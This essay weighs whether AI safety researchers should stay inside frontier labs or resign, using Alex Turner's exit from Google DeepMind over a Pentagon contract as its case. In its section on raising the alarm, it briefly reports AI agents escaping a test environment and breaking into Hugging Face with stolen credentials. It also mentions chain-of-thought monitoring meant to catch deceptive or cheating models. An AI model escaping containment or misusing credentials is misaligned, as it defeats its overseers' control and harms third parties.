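# Should AI safety researchers stay inside the labs or resign? The argument over Alex Turner's exit from Google DeepMind

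## The Pentagon contract and Turner's departure

Alex Turner is an AI alignment researcher who worked until 9 June 2026 at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He left because Google had agreed six weeks earlier to let the US military use those models in classified work for any lawful purpose. On 15 July he published a long essay about the decision. The essay reopened an old argument among people who work on AI safety about whether they do more good inside the companies that build the most capable AI or by resigning and saying why.

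Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems that may become more capable than the people checking them. *My Research* (Turner, 2024) lists "low-impact AI" first, meaning methods for getting a system to finish a task while disturbing as little else as possible. Before joining Google, Turner was an intern and then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At Google DeepMind, Turner was a safety researcher (someone who studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic). Military contracts were not part of his job, and not everyone who later resigned over the Pentagon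 contract worked on safety.

### What DeepMind and Google had promised

DeepMind was an independent company until its founders sold it to Google in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed the Pentagon deal, the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner gives this quotation in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a short version of his essay. If Hassabis described the agreement accurately, this was the widest promise of all, since it covered intelligence work as well as weapons and made no exception for defensive uses.

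Google made its own promise four years later, after a staff revolt over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, several quit, and management decided not to renew the contract. Days after Google confirmed that decision, AP reported, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google listed technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the same post, Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans'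 healthcare, and search and rescue.

A few weeks later DeepMind signed a pledge that was narrower but stricter on its one subject, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, commits signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The organisers announced it at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, by which time more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed; it now has 5,218 signatures. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, names Google DeepMind among the organisations that signed, and Hassabis, Russell, Elon Musk and the AI scientist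 Yoshua Bengio among the individuals. Common Dreams (2018) adds DeepMind's other two co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist by the time of the Pentagon deal.

The pledge's organisers defined the category of weapons narrowly. As Conn explains, it excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. But the text includes no test for what counts as "support", and no provision for a signatory whose employer sells a general-purpose model to an army that might, among many other uses, build it into a weapon. Much of Turner's quarrel with his former colleagues concerns this omission.

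On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that democracies should lead in AI amid a global competition for it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced the list with a commitment to responsible development with "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

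Hassabis later told an interviewer that "Nothing's changed about our principles," in an exchange that Turner reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis said the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that no one can remove the prohibitions and also say that nothing changed. The 2018 text partly supports Hassabis, since it included a weighing of benefits against risks, both as a general aim and in the entry on technologies that cause overall harm. But Google removed the entries on weapons and surveillance, which were flat refusals with no such test.

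### The demand for "all lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the Pentagon's leadership a new AI strategy in a memo headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, and both names remain in use.) According to a summary for suppliers, Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, the strategy requires officials to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. Counting from the memo's date, the deadline for officials, and in practice for every AI company that wanted the department's business, was 8 July.

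"All lawful use" terms let the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no binding limits set by the company. These terms are a concern because the law allows so much. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts said that US agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. The laws of war apply to weapons, but the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is its own directive, which it can rewrite. A later presidential memorandum required it to do so within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Turner was also worried because the Pentagon had already declared lawful a series of strikes off the Venezuelan coast that killed more than 150 people, and independent legal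 experts had called some of its conduct potential war crimes.

Anthropic, the company that refused, held a $200 million Pentagon contract that ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. These were red lines, meaning uses that a company or person commits in advance to refuse. In the last week of February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to drop them. By Turner's account, Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, invoke the Defense Production Act to compel supply, and label the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not.

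Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the label as one of several designations historically reserved for Chinese- or Russian-owned companies such as Huawei. Hegseth also appeared to threaten to bar every Pentagon supplier from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have been fatal to the company because it rents its computing from Amazon. Anthropic held to its terms. President Trump announced that the department would stop working with the company, and the Pentagon applied the label and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and Turner notes that a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

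The government argued that a start-up has no right to dictate national policy. But limits on use are common in technology contracts, as Chatham House points out, and a buyer who dislikes them can go to another supplier. The Pentagon did so on the day of the deadline, when OpenAI announced its own classified deal. OpenAI said the deal protected the same red lines that Anthropic had defended, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. After a backlash from customers and staff, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began amending it. Musk's company xAI also agreed to supply models for classified use. Labs still negotiating with the Pentagon had now seen the consequences of refusing and how quickly a competitor would take the work.

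### What Google signed

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, more than 560 employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to reject the deal. The technology news site The Information broke the story within hours. Turner's essay dates that report to 27 April, but Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) dates it to the 28th. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on the messaging app Signal.

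The full contract is secret. Outsiders know its terms only from Google's statements and from people who described or quoted it to journalists, but these accounts agree on the main points. The deal extends an existing $200 million contract and permits use for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of their targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used" in these ways. Under the contract, Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

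Experts told Nolan that the wording on surveillance and weapons puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The phrase "should not" expresses a shared expectation, whereas "shall not" would have created a duty. Even a binding version would have been looser than the 2018 pledge might suggest, because its limit depends on the word "appropriate", which no report of the contract defines.

Google's deal differs most from OpenAI's in its provision on filters. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and use software to block others, so a lab with weak contract terms might still have relied on these safeguards to limit how its models were used. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI kept full control of its safety systems, according to The Decoder's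 *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Bullock also thought that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's gave none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. However, Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that clauses elsewhere in it might undo its assurances.

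A DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. But he worried that the deal would set a precedent, because terms that a company accepts for today's models will be hard to tighten for more capable ones.

### Google's defence

Google made no announcement to its staff. The closest thing to one, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, was a note from Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* quotes Walker as writing that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, including on classified projects in cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. He argued that staying engaged with governments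 would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems anyway. He agreed that the tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and said that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

That last argument is the strongest as a description of the market. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. The treatment of Anthropic had also shown that refusing carried a real risk. But the argument does not explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI seems to have obtained. The point about open-source models is less persuasive, since the Pentagon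 is unlikely to have fought so hard over access to the leading labs' models if freely available ones had worked as well.

Google could also point to its withdrawal in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, although the official reason was a lack of resources. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* interprets this as a sign that Google will sell general-purpose AI but not systems like the drone swarms. Turner credits Google for withdrawing but asks how such a review could work under the new contract. The drone contest specified what the product was for, but under "all lawful use" terms nobody has to tell Google what the military is doing with Gemini, so its reviewers may never have a particular use to evaluate.

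Management offered the reassurance that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning it could send requests to a commercial model and receive answers. A provider can ordinarily scan such requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Gemini will run on servers inside military data centres with no connection back to Google, so Google could not scan the requests.

Google has not changed its position since. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report from 21 October, reports a spokesperson's statement that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with its acceptable use policy and its AI Principles. The current version of those principles dates from February 2025.

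### Turner's exit

Turner had campaigned inside the company against such a deal for two months before the signing. When the deal became public, he wrote on X that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and called this "shameful". He stayed for six more weeks. On his last day, he posted in an internal DeepMind channel about the contradiction between Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed and the principles Hassabis had helped rewrite. He published the essay five weeks after he left, on his website and on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

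This account comes from one participant, Turner. He says he does not quote anyone's private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He tells readers that they cannot verify those descriptions and should weight them accordingly. The public part of the story, from the 2018 pledge to the reported contract terms, does not depend on his account.

It leaves open what people inside a frontier lab should do when the company is about to cross a line that they or the company once promised to hold. They can stay and push from within, which is roughly Hassabis's view, since someone "at the table" can help decide safety questions when they come up. They can resign and state their objection publicly, as Turner did. Or they can threaten to leave over a particular decision before the company makes it, as Turner wanted Jeff Dean to do.

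## The case for staying and pushing from within

Demis Hassabis settled on working from within only after he had tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not govern whatever powerful AI DeepMind eventually built. Pichai refused. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography that Turner quotes at length, Hassabis says he had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that would hold whatever the people in charge wanted. He came to think no such rules were available. A governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", he said, and a charter written years ahead would probably draw its lines in the wrong places.

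So Hassabis put his effort into earning Google's trust, "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He expected this to give him a say when safety issues came up, and he expected colleagues who had succeeded together to rely on each other. He called this growing up, a move "from idealist to realist, but hopefully still with your values". This is the best-known version of the argument for a seat at the table.

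Google's history partly supports his low opinion of written rules. Its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue lasted less than seven years. But Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the list's removal, so a lack of safety-minded leaders does not explain why it failed.

Turner thinks Hassabis has this backwards, because the point of a principle is to bind people before they are tempted to decide that the benefits justify an exception. He argues that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but with worse incentives: shares in the company, friendships with colleagues, and a self-image tied to the firm. Outsiders also cannot see what that person argued for. Turner would rather design arrangements that need less trust. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist still at DeepMind, has published a similar criticism.

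Turner then asks what Hassabis's seat has achieved. Hassabis held it throughout the events of the essay, and the classified deal still gave the objecting employees no binding term. Turner allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but says Google's terms were already close to the worst he had imagined possible. This is fair evidence but not proof, because Turner was not in the negotiations, the contract is secret, and a person with real influence can still lose one argument, especially against a government that had just threatened to ruin a competitor. The result does hurt Hassabis's case for relying on personal trust. He preferred it to boards and charters because those give way under pressure, but on the public record it held up no better under the pressure of the Pentagon deal.

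Another weakness of relying on a person is that people leave, and a successor does not inherit the trust that Hassabis spent a decade building. In a comment added after publication, Turner described Hassabis as "basically out" and mentioned a new senior vice president leading DeepMind.

### Who takes the job instead

Most other arguments for staying predate the Pentagon dispute and are about labs in general. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, made several of them in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. He gave the interview before Google signed the contract, so he was not responding to Turner.

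The simplest argument for staying is that the company will replace a researcher who resigns, and the replacement may care less about safety. Whether that matters depends on how much one employee's priorities affect what a company does, and Nanda thinks they affect it a good deal. He once suspected that a lab would adopt any safety measure that made money and block any that did not, leaving a safety team with little to do. He now calls this "incredibly wrong in many ways". Large companies do not employ people to search the whole firm for missed opportunities, so useful safety work can go undone for years even though nobody objects to it. When a problem becomes urgent, engineers usually turn to the standard fix of training the model on more examples of the right behaviour. Nanda expects that to fail for a problem like deception. Someone needs to have prepared better tools beforehand, and a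 replacement with a more ordinary outlook probably would not have done so.

One critic on AI safety career forums, who advises every software engineer who asks against joining a frontier lab, says the case for working inside one holds only if three things are true. The safety-minded recruit must speed up the lab's progress no more than another hire would, make the lab meaningfully safer, and have no better use for their skills elsewhere. The critic grants that the first may be true but doubts the second, because labs favour safety work that serves the next product or gives them an excuse to keep scaling. The critic rejects the third and calls joining a lab an unforced error, because policy and technical governance are short of people with exactly these skills.

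If the danger is that a careless person will fill the post, the argument also implies, awkwardly, that safety researchers should go to the labs with the weakest safety culture, where carelessness is most likely. Wiblin, the podcast's host, put this to Nanda, who partly agreed. Nanda wants every lab to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks many people would achieve little at a lab whose leaders aren't interested in their work. The few who might succeed need experience of large organisations, some initiative, an ability to work contentedly with people they disagree with, and independence of mind. Nanda himself finds it hard to stay independent-minded, and he advises anyone who is no better at it to stay away from such labs.

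The argument covers only part of what Turner did. He studied alignment and had no role in military sales, so a less committed successor would weaken Google's alignment research without making the Pentagon contract worse. On the contract, Turner himself thought most staff were replaceable. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, so he concentrated on one very senior scientist.

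The Pentagon has tried to make AI companies replaceable too. One commenter on Turner's essay doubted that a Google at odds with President Trump would achieve anything "besides losing money and losing people with integrity". Turner agrees that Musk's xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. But he thinks an earlier show of independence might have let Google form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and three refusals would have been much harder to work around than one. After the eight new agreements, a senior Pentagon official said the department would never again depend on a single AI provider. By May, such a coalition would have had less leverage than in February, when it might have worked.

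### Access to the models

Nanda next argues that whether safety research gets used depends on where it is done. Anyone who wants Google to build a new safety technique into Gemini must satisfy the people who run Gemini. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda says they ask whether the technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, what it costs to run, and how much existing code it disrupts.

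Outsiders often overlook two practical constraints on safety methods. A filter meant to catch users planning a cybercrime must almost never flag ordinary requests, yet Nanda says academic papers often omit this check. A method that alters the model's internal calculations may need hardly any extra computing power and still meet resistance, because many other teams depend on the same heavily optimised code. DeepMind's safety team knows these constraints, has access to tests that the company does not publish, and can write the code itself. Busy decision-makers find it easier to accept finished code than to assign engineers to an outsider's idea.

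Nanda also values labs' formal risk frameworks, which commit a company to having protections ready before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered DeepMind's early warning for models that could help with cyberattacks. He says this created a "managed crisis" in which the safety team suddenly had colleagues' attention while there was still time to act.

According to Wiblin, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks many researchers would have more freedom outside the labs, where they can choose their own problems. Nanda does not really dispute this. He praises METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, for fantastic work, and attributes their success to talking with lab staff throughout a project instead of arriving with results at the end. So outsiders can do valuable research, but they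 need someone inside to take it up. This is a good argument for some safety researchers staying, but it is much less help in deciding whether any particular researcher should.

The forum critic objects to the work itself. The critic concedes that labs produce good alignment research, but says they put far more effort into making models powerful and use whatever helps with that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training, began as alignment research and was a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. Researchers may also have signed agreements not to take important findings elsewhere.

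Nanda accepts the overlap but draws the opposite conclusion. Safety research aims to make models do what people want, so he suspects that work which never makes a model more useful is bad safety research. He would judge a project by whether it advances safety more than general ability. The two positions depend on different estimates of the danger. If every increase in capability brings catastrophe closer, and no lab knows how to control what it is building, then even a project that passes Nanda's test may do harm. His test is sensible if there is still time to fix problems as they appear, and in that case the critic's position would rule out most of the useful work.

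Turner's essay raises a complication specific to Google. Nanda's team favours monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, because a model that plans to deceive people may reveal the plan there. Turner thinks any credible safety case for Gemini would rely heavily on this monitoring. But it requires trained people with access to the reasoning. If Gemini runs on isolated servers in a military data centre, as Turner guesses, Google's overseers will not see its reasoning, and by default the military will have nobody trained to replace them. Researchers inside Google could then do everything Nanda hopes for and still have no influence over how one of the most sensitive deployments works. Turner hopes the military will develop the expertise itself.

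### Influence over decisions

Nanda describes a more modest kind of influence than Hassabis had at the very top, one that a research scientist might realistically have. He argues that decision-makers in a large organisation are busy and depend on advisers, so a safety researcher can do a lot of good by becoming a "neutral, trusted technical advisor". He names his manager, Rohin Shah, as someone who has moved DeepMind in safer directions this way. Most of Nanda's colleagues instead do research that helps the few senior people in this role, for example by showing that a technique works or by making it cheaper.

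Barnes had told Wiblin that many technical people join labs hoping to influence management decisions, then find that this takes different skills. They would need to talk to everyone concerned and build agreement, but they spend their days on research. Nanda saw some truth in this. He thought that joining a lab out of concern for safety, with no further plan, was "probably better than nothing".

The forum critic is harsher, arguing that to steer a lab from inside, a newcomer would have to gain influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push the organisation against its financial interests, and survive the backlash for long enough to make a difference. The critic believes safety-minded people have already tried this and "the incentives won". In a related debate, another forum user suggested that people underestimate how far money and prestige shape their beliefs, and that nearly everyone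 thinks they influence others more than others influence them. They cannot all be right, since every act of influence has someone on the receiving end. A few senior people could still influence others far more than they are influenced, as Nanda says Shah has, but a new recruit should not expect to.

OpenAI has the longest record of creating and disbanding safety teams. It announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and dissolved a second team, AGI Readiness, that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third, Mission Alignment, after 16 months and gave its leader the title of "chief futurist". People who doubt that staying gives researchers influence cite this history, and Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment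 leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the first two teams ended after their leaders had left, so someone who favours staying could read the same events as a warning about what such departures do to a safety team.

Turner bluntly asks colleagues who say they must stay to keep Google on a good course, "What steering?" He writes that the Pentagon deal may have been the clearest red line the Gemini project will ever face, and that employees who cared about it got no binding provision. He asks when their presence would produce one if it could not then.

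The question is a fair one for anyone who claims influence over which customers Google serves, but Nanda made a different claim. He says safety staff succeed by finding measures that also help colleagues who care about product quality. Monitoring a model's reasoning, for example, catches a model that cheats on its tasks, which customers dislike, and might one day catch something worse. A limit on military use offers no such overlap, because the company would lose a customer and possibly the government's goodwill. Nanda's theory therefore gives little reason to expect that employees would have won on the contract, and their defeat does not show that they lack influence over how Google trains and tests Gemini. It does suggest that they have very little influence when safety conflicts with the company's interests, which is when the public would most want them to have it.

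### Saving influence for later

People who stay silent about one bad decision often say they are keeping their influence for a worse one. Nanda makes a similar argument about credibility. He wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen when the team finds something concerning. He also thinks the wider safety community should be slow to break off relationships over predictions that might turn out wrong. Even the forum critic agrees that safety staff who remain at labs have limited professional capital and must use it carefully to keep their jobs.

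Turner relates the argument to people outside Google. On 25 February 2026, two days before Anthropic's deadline, he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Stuart Russell chairs. Turner asked Russell from the floor what he would say to Google and OpenAI, which were still negotiating. Russell replied that the association would probably poll its members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. In his closing remarks, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket", and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favor of a statement. The association never held the poll or issued a statement. Turner says he repeatedly asked its interim director, Mark Nitzberg, over the next two months for something much smaller, such as a private introduction from Russell to senior people at Google, but no introduction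 came.

Turner grants that a public statement against the administration would have used up some of the association's political capital, so a wish to save it could explain the association's silence. He does not think that wish explains refusing private help, which he calls "costless". This overstates it a little, because an introduction lends the introducer's name to a campaign, and Russell might have had his own reasons for not wanting to approach Google that way. Turner gives only his side of these exchanges. Still, few kinds of help require less than an introduction, and someone saving influence for a major decision on autonomous weapons should have welcomed such an easy way to affect one. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration is part of the explanation.

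People who save their influence for a bigger decision can always find a reason to keep waiting, because neither they nor anyone else can prove that the right moment has come. It would help if people who join a lab announced in advance which developments would make them reconsider and which would make them leave, as one suggestion in the forum debates had it. The same list included living well below a lab salary, so that the money is easier to give up, and keeping enough friends outside the company. These precautions address the incentives that Turner says affect people with influence inside a lab. But they depend on employees keeping their promise, and several of the senior people whom Turner criticises had already made a promise in the 2018 pledge.

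### Agreeing on paper and dragging one's feet

A commenter on LessWrong offered a different defense of Google's leaders, that they may have signed the deal without intending to help much. The commenter cited Bulgaria in the Second World War, whose government made enthusiastic agreements with Nazi Germany and then let "logistical and administrative issues" get in the way of sending soldiers to the front and Jews and Roma to their deaths. Big technology companies might be in a similar position, able to behave better than the US government but not to defy it openly. Leaders following such a policy could not admit to it, because it works only if it looks like incompetence.

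Turner agreed that this is often a smart strategy, but he did not see how Google could be following it under a contract that gives it no veto and requires it to help with the filters. He also considered the people who would have to be part of the plan. He thought that Google co-founder Sergey Brin supported the deal and that the other co-founder, Larry Page, had lost interest. Jeff Dean had opposed it, though not very firmly, and had since left the company. Turner believed that Hassabis had persuaded himself the deal was right, that Pichai was adapting to the political climate, and that Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business that sells to governments, could not be expected to resist. These are Turner's impressions, and he did not work closely with most of these people.

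Turner's point about the contract is weaker than he makes it sound, because engineers can delay work without having a veto. An engineer asked to loosen a filter can take three months over it, and the clause that requires Google to help cannot ensure that the help is quick or good. His second point is stronger, because a few engineers working slowly does not amount to company policy, and managers who want the work done can give it to someone else. Another reader asked how a deliberately unhelpful Gemini would look any different from the present one, given how well or badly it suits military work now. Nobody outside the company could tell, so covert resistance is possible in principle, but staff who stay in the hope of it also cannot know whether their bosses are resisting or complying.

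### Raising the alarm

The last general argument is that somebody has to be inside to notice when a lab does something dangerous. As companies grow more secretive and use more powerful models internally before releasing them, outsiders may learn of a crisis too late.

The forum critic has some sympathy with this argument but gives three reasons to doubt it. Labs restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so most employees will not see what they are waiting to report. An insider can usually raise the alarm only once, because the company can move them off sensitive work even if the law forbids firing them. Finally, there may never be a single unmistakable moment to speak up. Evidence that seems damning to an expert may mean little to a politician, which tempts the insider to wait for something clearer.

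Turner's experience fits the first of these. Despite his campaigning, he learned of the signing from a group chat. His case is more encouraging about whether insiders can speak at all. He criticised the proposed terms in an internal channel, where more than 125 colleagues marked his message with a heart, and later attacked the signed deal on X, yet he left by his own choice. He had been careful, though, refusing to speak to journalists throughout the internal campaign, even off the record.

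Events at OpenAI in the autumn, though unrelated to Turner or military contracts, make it harder to assume that safety staff can speak freely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact; the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

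OpenAI accuses all three of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that each of the three broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that reads "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

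The three give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied in public. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says this implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang's case concerns an executive's email account. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from the three to the company's safety oversight bodies, says that Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

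The letter also denies that any of them leaked information for a September article about whether OpenAI's newer models were becoming harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives as he did it, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

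Outsiders can't settle this yet, because OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail for anyone to judge them, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves well. METR might know whether Korbak overstepped, but it declined to comment to NPR.

For a safety researcher deciding whether to stay, though, much of the damage is the same whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues call researchers inside the company "a frontline defense against things going wrong" and say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they were working on it. If a company can dismiss people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, those who remain have to guess what they may say to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce the guessing by publishing clear rules, as the letter asks, and the memo says the company strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. Even if OpenAI's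 version is entirely correct, the case shows that safety researchers are not exempt from confidentiality, and an insider with specific evidence of danger would usually have to share confidential information to convince anyone.

Employees seem to risk less by sharing general opinions than by disclosing specific facts. In July, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Wang had coined the letter's central term, "pacing". That is substantial open dissent from people who kept their jobs. But the signatories were sharing their opinions, and the alarm-raising argument requires that employees also be able to tell the public what they know.

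No safety researcher at Google DeepMind appears to have explained in public why they stayed after the Pentagon contract. Nanda gave his interview before the contract, and Kirsch's essay criticises the company's reliance on trust. Some staff may have good reasons they cannot give, since an employee who had quietly won a concession would probably have to break a confidence to say so.

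## The case for leaving and saying why in public

People who defend resignation often mix two arguments. The first is that some work is wrong to do, and a decent person refuses it even when refusing changes nothing. The second is that a public resignation might change what outsiders believe, whom the company can hire, or how seriously anyone takes its next promise. Evidence that a resignation achieved nothing would refute the second argument but not the first.

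Turner uses both, but he describes his own exit mainly as a matter of conscience. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says that after the signing he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". He had little reason to think leaving would undo the contract, since he had already decided that Google would not care about losing 100 engineers of his rank. In his preface for LessWrong readers, he admits that he cannot tell them "I defied and then I won", only that he defied.

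### What the pledge requires

Turner directs his argument about duty at people who signed the 2018 pledge not to take part in or support work on lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that Google is trying to build the best AI in the world and supply it to the US military, which wants AI for autonomous weapons. He points out that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for these weapons than for the Marines. Under the contract, Google cannot veto any lawful use. A signatory who keeps building Gemini is therefore improving something the Pentagon may well put into the kind of weapon he promised not to support. Turner concludes that this "looks a damn lot like" support.

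Turner acknowledges the objection that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons is not the same as agreeing to build them. The parties even wrote that the system "should not be used" for such weapons without appropriate human oversight. He replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google's leaders cannot be certain what the Pentagon does with Gemini, but only because they agreed to a deal that doesn't require anyone to tell them. Criminal law often treats wilful blindness similarly, so a courier who deliberately avoids looking inside a suitcase cannot easily plead ignorance of the drugs in it.

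This answers the part of the objection about ignorance well, but the rest less well. Companies that sell steel, electricity and office software to armies do not ask what each order is for, and few people would say that a steelworker supports every weapon with steel in it. Gemini is a general-purpose product too. Google's position is worse than the steel company's because Google agreed to adjust safety filters when the government asks, which is active help with whatever the government wants to do. On the other hand, one DeepMind critic of the deal thought current language models too slow and too large to run on a drone, so the support may so far be mostly hypothetical. The pledge does not define "support", so a reasonable signatory could decide either way on whether the deal counts.

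Turner's practical demand still holds despite this uncertainty. He gives signatories three honest options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. "Wearing the pledge while saying nothing," he writes, "isn't one of them." Anyone who thinks he has misread the word "support" can take the first option. Writing a few paragraphs and perhaps irritating their employer is not much to ask of people who signed a public promise.

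Renouncing the pledge is a stranger option, because people cannot normally cancel a promise by announcing that they have changed their minds. Only the person they made it to can release them, and the signatories made this one to the world at large, so there is nobody to ask. Someone who renounces it still breaks the promise, but does so openly, so other people can stop relying on it. Turner is asking for honesty here more than for fidelity, but elsewhere he is stricter. He writes that even if Dean and Hassabis did everything in their power to stop the deal and lost, they had still taken a pledge, and the point of a pledge is that it binds "even when it is personally costly".

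Hassabis could honestly renounce the pledge he signed in 2018. In the interview where he said that nothing had changed about Google's principles, he also said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. A person might well have signed the pledge and come to regret it for that reason. Turner considers this reasoning a false choice. Even if democracies do need autonomous weapons to survive, he argues, Google could have offered the military only the uses it approved of, or signed an agreement under pressure and then lobbied Congress for legal safeguards. Whoever is right, Hassabis defended Google's principles in the interview and did not address his pledge.

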